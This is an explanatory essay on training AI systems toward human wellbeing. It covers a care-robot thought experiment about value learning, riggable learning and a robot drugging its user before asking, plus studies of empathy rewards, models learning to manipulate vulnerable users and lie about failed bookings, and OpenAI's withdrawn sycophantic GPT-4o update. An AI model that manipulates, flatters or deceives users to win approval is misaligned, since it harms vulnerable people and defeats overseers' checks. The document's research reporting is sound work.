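Nobody can write down exactly what is good for Anna, so the designers could leave the robot uncertain about it and let it learn from her choices. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that she would welcome a mild sedative tonight. Giving it to her is worth 1 if she would and −3 if she wouldn't, so giving it without asking is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average. Asking first and respecting her answer is worth 0.9 on average, because the robot then never gives it against her will. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent uncertain about its goal may plan for several possible goals, which could make it more careful about side effects.

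The benefit of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 99.9% certainty, asking is worth only 0.003 more than not asking, which may be less than the trouble of waking her. So relying on the robot's uncertainty offers little protection when the robot is confidently wrong.

Critics also doubt that people's choices reveal enough about their values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, notes that many different sets of values are consistent with any given behaviour. If Anna keeps buying cigarettes, she may value smoking, or she may want to stop and be unable to. Her choices also can't show how much she values the happiness of strangers her actions will never affect. Demski cites a result by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. An explanation that gets a person's values exactly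 backwards can be as simple as the correct one, if it assumes that she always chooses what she likes least.

In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard points out that people learn one another's values anyway, and he expects much more intelligent machines to do so too. Demski concludes, more cautiously, that people must bring prior knowledge to the task and that an AI would need the same knowledge. Everitt and colleagues explain that the AI never observes Anna's true values, so it can't learn from data how they lead to her choices. The designer has to supply that knowledge, and if the designer gets it wrong, the AI may dismiss a genuine correction from Anna as uninformative.

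The AI may also influence the answers it learns from. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child who has learned to want that, while becoming a doctor is worth only 1 to a child who has learned to want that. If both parents would give the same answer, the child learns that answer by asking either one. But if the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and gains more by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*.

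The care robot could rig its learning by choosing when to ask Anna about the drug, since she would say no before being given it but yes afterward. If her latest answer is the one that counts, the robot has an incentive to drug her before asking. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading, in which the AI changes people's values to make them easier to satisfy. The incentive follows from the design alone, though researchers have begun to measure how far trained language models manipulate people.

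Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the AI's actions can't change what it expects to learn on average. The robot's expected estimate and Anna's expected wellbeing are equal in a similar way, but this kind of equality doesn't stop an agent from manipulating its goal. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to reverse the goal. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the goal anyway, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

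The stronger requirement is that Anna's answers should be evidence about a fact that the robot can't change. Armstrong and colleagues propose meeting it by asking what Anna would have said if the robot had followed a harmless default policy, such as doing nothing. The robot would then gain nothing by drugging her before it asked. But as Everitt and colleagues point out, this kind of agent may ignore real corrections that people wouldn't have made under the default. If Anna discovers after a month of the robot's attention that she hates being fussed over, the robot could disregard her complaint, because she wouldn't have made it if the robot had left her alone.

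## Language models trained on predicted human feelings

Researchers and companies have already trained language models on estimates of how people feel. In research systems, the estimate often comes from a second language model that simulates a troubled user. In at least one commercial product, it has come from real users clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

### A simulated user's mood as the reward

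*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small, openly available model, to comfort people by rewarding it according to a simulated user's mood. The simulator comes from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team at Tencent. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, plays a person with a personality, a troubling situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 reasons through a series of questions about how this person would react. It then updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 and writes the person's next message. The conversation lasts at most ten turns and ends early if the score falls to 0. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

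Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable", a word AI researchers normally use for tasks like mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one. The simulated person's mood can't be checked this way, because it is only the number DeepSeek-V3 produces. People can inspect the reasoning behind the number, but it still depends on one model's judgment.

Training raised the average score in 100 test conversations from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 dropped from 76% to 9%. The model's mathematics score fell from 77.8 to 76.6 and its coding score rose from 26.7 to 28.0, so it lost little general ability.

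However, DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both the training and the test. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) retested an RLVER model with three newer judges and added two benchmarks, EQBench3 and EMPA. EQBench3 tests emotional intelligence through role play and the analysis of conversations. EMPA measures how well a model supports a particular person over a whole conversation. Each cell in the table gives the untrained model's score, then the RLVER model's score.

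| Judge | Original benchmark | EQBench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 → 46.5 | 42.5 → 44.2 | 15.4 → 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 → 53.1 | 43.4 → 44.0 | 16.0 → 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 → 65.0 | 32.1 → 32.0 | 23.0 → 19.2 |

The model still did much better than before on the original benchmark, so it hadn't merely learned the quirks of DeepSeek-V3. But the improvement hardly carried over to the other benchmarks. On EQBench3 its scores changed by less than two points, and on EMPA they rose under only one of the three judges.

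### Empathy or flattery

Wang and colleagues checked whether the model was exploiting the score. They had trained it with many different personalities and intentions, so that no single trick would please everyone. They also checked that the most successful versions weren't just writing longer replies, and had DeepSeek-V3 sort the replies by strategy. During training, praise and "deep empathy" became much more common and raised the score by increasing amounts, while advice stayed rare. They concluded that the model had learned genuine empathy.

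The check on length is fairly convincing, but the analysis of strategies can't rule out flattery. "Deep empathy" includes agreeing with the person's view and telling a story from the supporter's own life, which a language model would have to invent. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the simulated person felt blameless and wanted the model to agree, and in another 57 the person wanted praise. So in about a quarter of the scenarios, the reward favoured agreement or praise whether or not the person deserved it. But in 132 others, the person wanted criticism or help with self-reflection, so a model that flattered everyone would not have earned the highest reward.

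Wang and colleagues built a simulated user that was harder to please than their original one. It revealed less about what it wanted and responded well to 33% of the strategies they tried, compared with 52% for the original. Models trained with the harder user did worse, even when tested with that user. In that test, the best type of model scored 44.7 after training with the harder user and 59.6 after training with the original. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model gets too little useful feedback from the harder user to learn much. The model trained with the original user scored 79.2 when tested with that user, so about 20 points of its score depended on the user being easier to please.

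### From a simulated mood to a person's wellbeing

The evidence that the emotion score matches human feelings is indirect. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 with a questionnaire about the quality of a relationship, but DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire from the simulated person's thoughts, which it had also written. In a better test, four people read 100 conversation excerpts and judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall. They agreed with the simulator 85% of the time on average, and with one another 79% of the time. The simulator therefore predicts what an onlooker would expect about as well as another onlooker does. None of the four was the person in distress, and they didn't judge how large the change should be.

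Simulated users can also be unrealistically pleasant. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were more cooperative, showed less frustration and gave more positive feedback than the people did. The tasks were practical, so the gap may differ for emotional support.

Newer training methods compute the reward differently. *MICA* (2026) represents a simulated user's unmet emotional needs as three coordinates and rewards each reply for bringing them closer to zero, much as the Possessor in the food game earned reward when a drive fell. Huang and colleagues' own method, CARE, writes new marking criteria at every turn, giving more weight to acknowledging feelings early in a conversation and to understanding the problem later. CARE scored higher than RLVER and MICA on all three benchmarks.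 Fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds, who didn't know which model wrote each reply, chose CARE's replies 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6% and MICA's 23.9%.

The annotators chose RLVER and MICA about equally often, although MICA had beaten RLVER by 18 to 32 points on the original benchmark. They were picking the best of three single replies, so this isn't an exact comparison of the two. Still, it suggests that people may not notice even a large gain in simulated mood.

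Even a perfect reading of someone's mood at the end of a conversation would leave out most of their wellbeing. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding AI. The relationship-seeking AI made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment, but this benefit shrank with repeated use, and a month of conversations did not improve their psychological or social health.

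Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that discomfort can also be part of a good outcome, as when an athlete suffers through training and is proud of the result. They add that a measure of one user's satisfaction ignores everyone else. For example, a user who is pleased when a chatbot tells him that a quarrel was entirely his brother's fault may be less likely to make peace.

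The emotion score is also easier to manipulate than the care robot's own estimate. A simulated user has only the information revealed in the conversation, so a convincing lie can raise the reward.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when lies and encouragement earn approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and training made it more likely to give the kinds of replies that earned a thumbs-up and less likely to give those that earned a thumbs-down. The researchers used four settings:

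- In therapy conversations, the user wants to do something harmful, such as using drugs, and approves of encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and disapproves if the model mentions it.
- In advice conversations, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and gives better feedback afterwards if they do it.
- In political conversations, the user approves of agreement.

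Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. The therapy model encouraged violence and drug use. The booking model told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, learned similar behaviour.

Most people seeking help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore made only a small minority of the therapy users exploitable, describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the model could identify such users from other clues.

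A small calculation shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose that a harmful reply gains 1 unit of approval from an exploitable user and loses 1 unit from anyone else. On average, a model that gives the harmful reply to everyone loses 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 per conversation, but a model that can tell the users apart gains 0.02 by giving it only to the exploitable ones. Making this group smaller weakens the incentive and probably slows learning, but some incentive remains as long as there are any exploitable users.

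The researchers also let a therapy model write out private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The reasoning may not be what produced the reply, but it shows that a model can express concern for someone's wellbeing while encouraging them to harm themselves.

The safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harm, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Without these examples, the harmful models often scored the same as the original model on those tests, and they always did when only 2% of users were exploitable. Another safeguard used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This reduced the harm in some settings, but the booking model switched from lying about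 bookings to steering users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

These experiments involved no real users, and the researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. The results show what this kind of training can produce when some users reward harm, but not how many real users do so.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

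Real users' clicks did affect GPT-4o, the widely used model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning too ready to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

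The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell from this episode how much the clicks contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

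As in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the usual tests missed the problem. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but users' approval is a poor way to detect problems if a model has learned to please them. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

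OpenAI's account describes a general change in the model's behaviour and gives no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users. But OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a small minority, such as 2%, would be 10 million people.

### Feedback after the consequences

A customer who has just heard that her flight is booked may click thumbs-up, but she wouldn't after being turned away at the airport. *RLHS* (2025) proposes Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which evaluators see a simulation of what happens next before they rate the model's advice. In three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, models trained this way were significantly more useful than models trained on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. Some evidence suggested that the benefit also carried over to other tasks.

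Simulating the consequences addresses a weakness of immediate ratings, but only if the simulation includes what the model has concealed. If the simulation also assumes that the booking succeeded, the simulated customer boards her flight and the lie still earns a good rating. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss complicated chains of cause and effect. A simulation may also stop too early, since someone who takes up smoking on a chatbot's advice may be pleased a week later and regret it 30 years later.

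Hindsight doesn't help if the advice changes what the person wants, as the contentment drug would change Anna's wishes. Rewarding a model for results months away could even encourage it to change people's wishes. Williams and colleagues cite other researchers who expect manipulation to be worst when models optimize over long periods. In their own attempts to train over up to ten steps, harm didn't increase significantly, which they attribute to unstable training. A model rewarded for low regret a year later could earn that reward by giving good advice or by gradually persuading people not to question their decisions.

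### Making "self" and "other" look alike

Researchers at AE Studio, a software company that also works on AI safety, tried to change how a model represents other people instead of rewarding it for their feelings. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes the method. The researchers run the model on a prompt that refers to the model itself and on a matching prompt that refers to someone else, and record the model's internal activity each time. Training then reduces

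```
D(A_self, A_other)
```

where *A* is the recorded activity and *D* measures how much the two recordings differ. If the recordings were (2, 1) and (0, 1), for example, their mean squared difference would be (4 + 0)/2 = 2, and training would push it towards 0. The hope is that a model that represents others much as it represents itself will be less inclined to deceive them.

The researchers trained three language models five times each, which took about 65 minutes in total. They then tested each resulting version on 250 examples adapted from a text scenario that measures a model's capacity to deceive. The paper reports that deceptive answers became much less common.

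The test is narrow because the examples are variations on one scenario and the training prompts came from only three pairs of templates. The model may simply have learned to answer questions about someone else as if they were about itself. Deception in this scenario means sending someone to the wrong place, so a model that names the place it would choose for itself looks honest even if it has no concern for the other person.

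A model also needs to distinguish itself from others, as the agent in the two-feature model did. To correct a user's mistake, a language model must track the difference between the user's beliefs and its own. The measure *D* doesn't separate the differences that support deception from the ones the model needs. Byrnes's objection to Millidge applies here too, since later training on tasks that require the distinction could restore it.

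Similarity between self and other does not by itself make the other's suffering matter to a model. Self-other overlap might make deception less likely, but it does not reward the model for anyone's wellbeing.

### What companies measure and what they reward

In its account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI lists what it considers when choosing rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The list doesn't include whether people are better off later. The company was researching emotional reliance but didn't yet check for it before launch. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its pre-launch checks, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if users seemed to like the new model.

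A launch test can stop a bad model from reaching users, but it doesn't teach the model to behave better. However, a model is much less likely to learn to exploit flaws in the test than flaws in a reward, because training constantly reinforces replies that raise the reward, whereas the company runs the test only before launch.

Some companies have gone further and used estimated feelings directly as a reward in their research. Tencent did so with RLVER, and researchers at another Chinese company, SenseTime, helped to develop CARE. Huang and colleagues warn that a reward like theirs could make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and recommend monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance. *Echo-N1* (2025) adds a second reward for a "captivating, human-like conversational style". This may make the system pleasant to talk to, but it also gives people a reason to keep talking whether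 or not the conversation helps them.

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing. Companies could measure this by, for example, whether users have fewer regrets and make steady progress towards their goals. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think problems through with them or challenge them, and they could always overrule it. Anderson and colleagues observe that companies rarely find out whether a conversation helped with the problem that prompted it, and have little reason to ask because they earn money from continued use.

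Outcomes like these would be hard to turn into a reward for individual replies. Suppose a better model raises people's life satisfaction after a year by a hundredth of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need to follow up about 157,000 users of each model. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do this to choose between two models, but it still wouldn't know which replies had helped.
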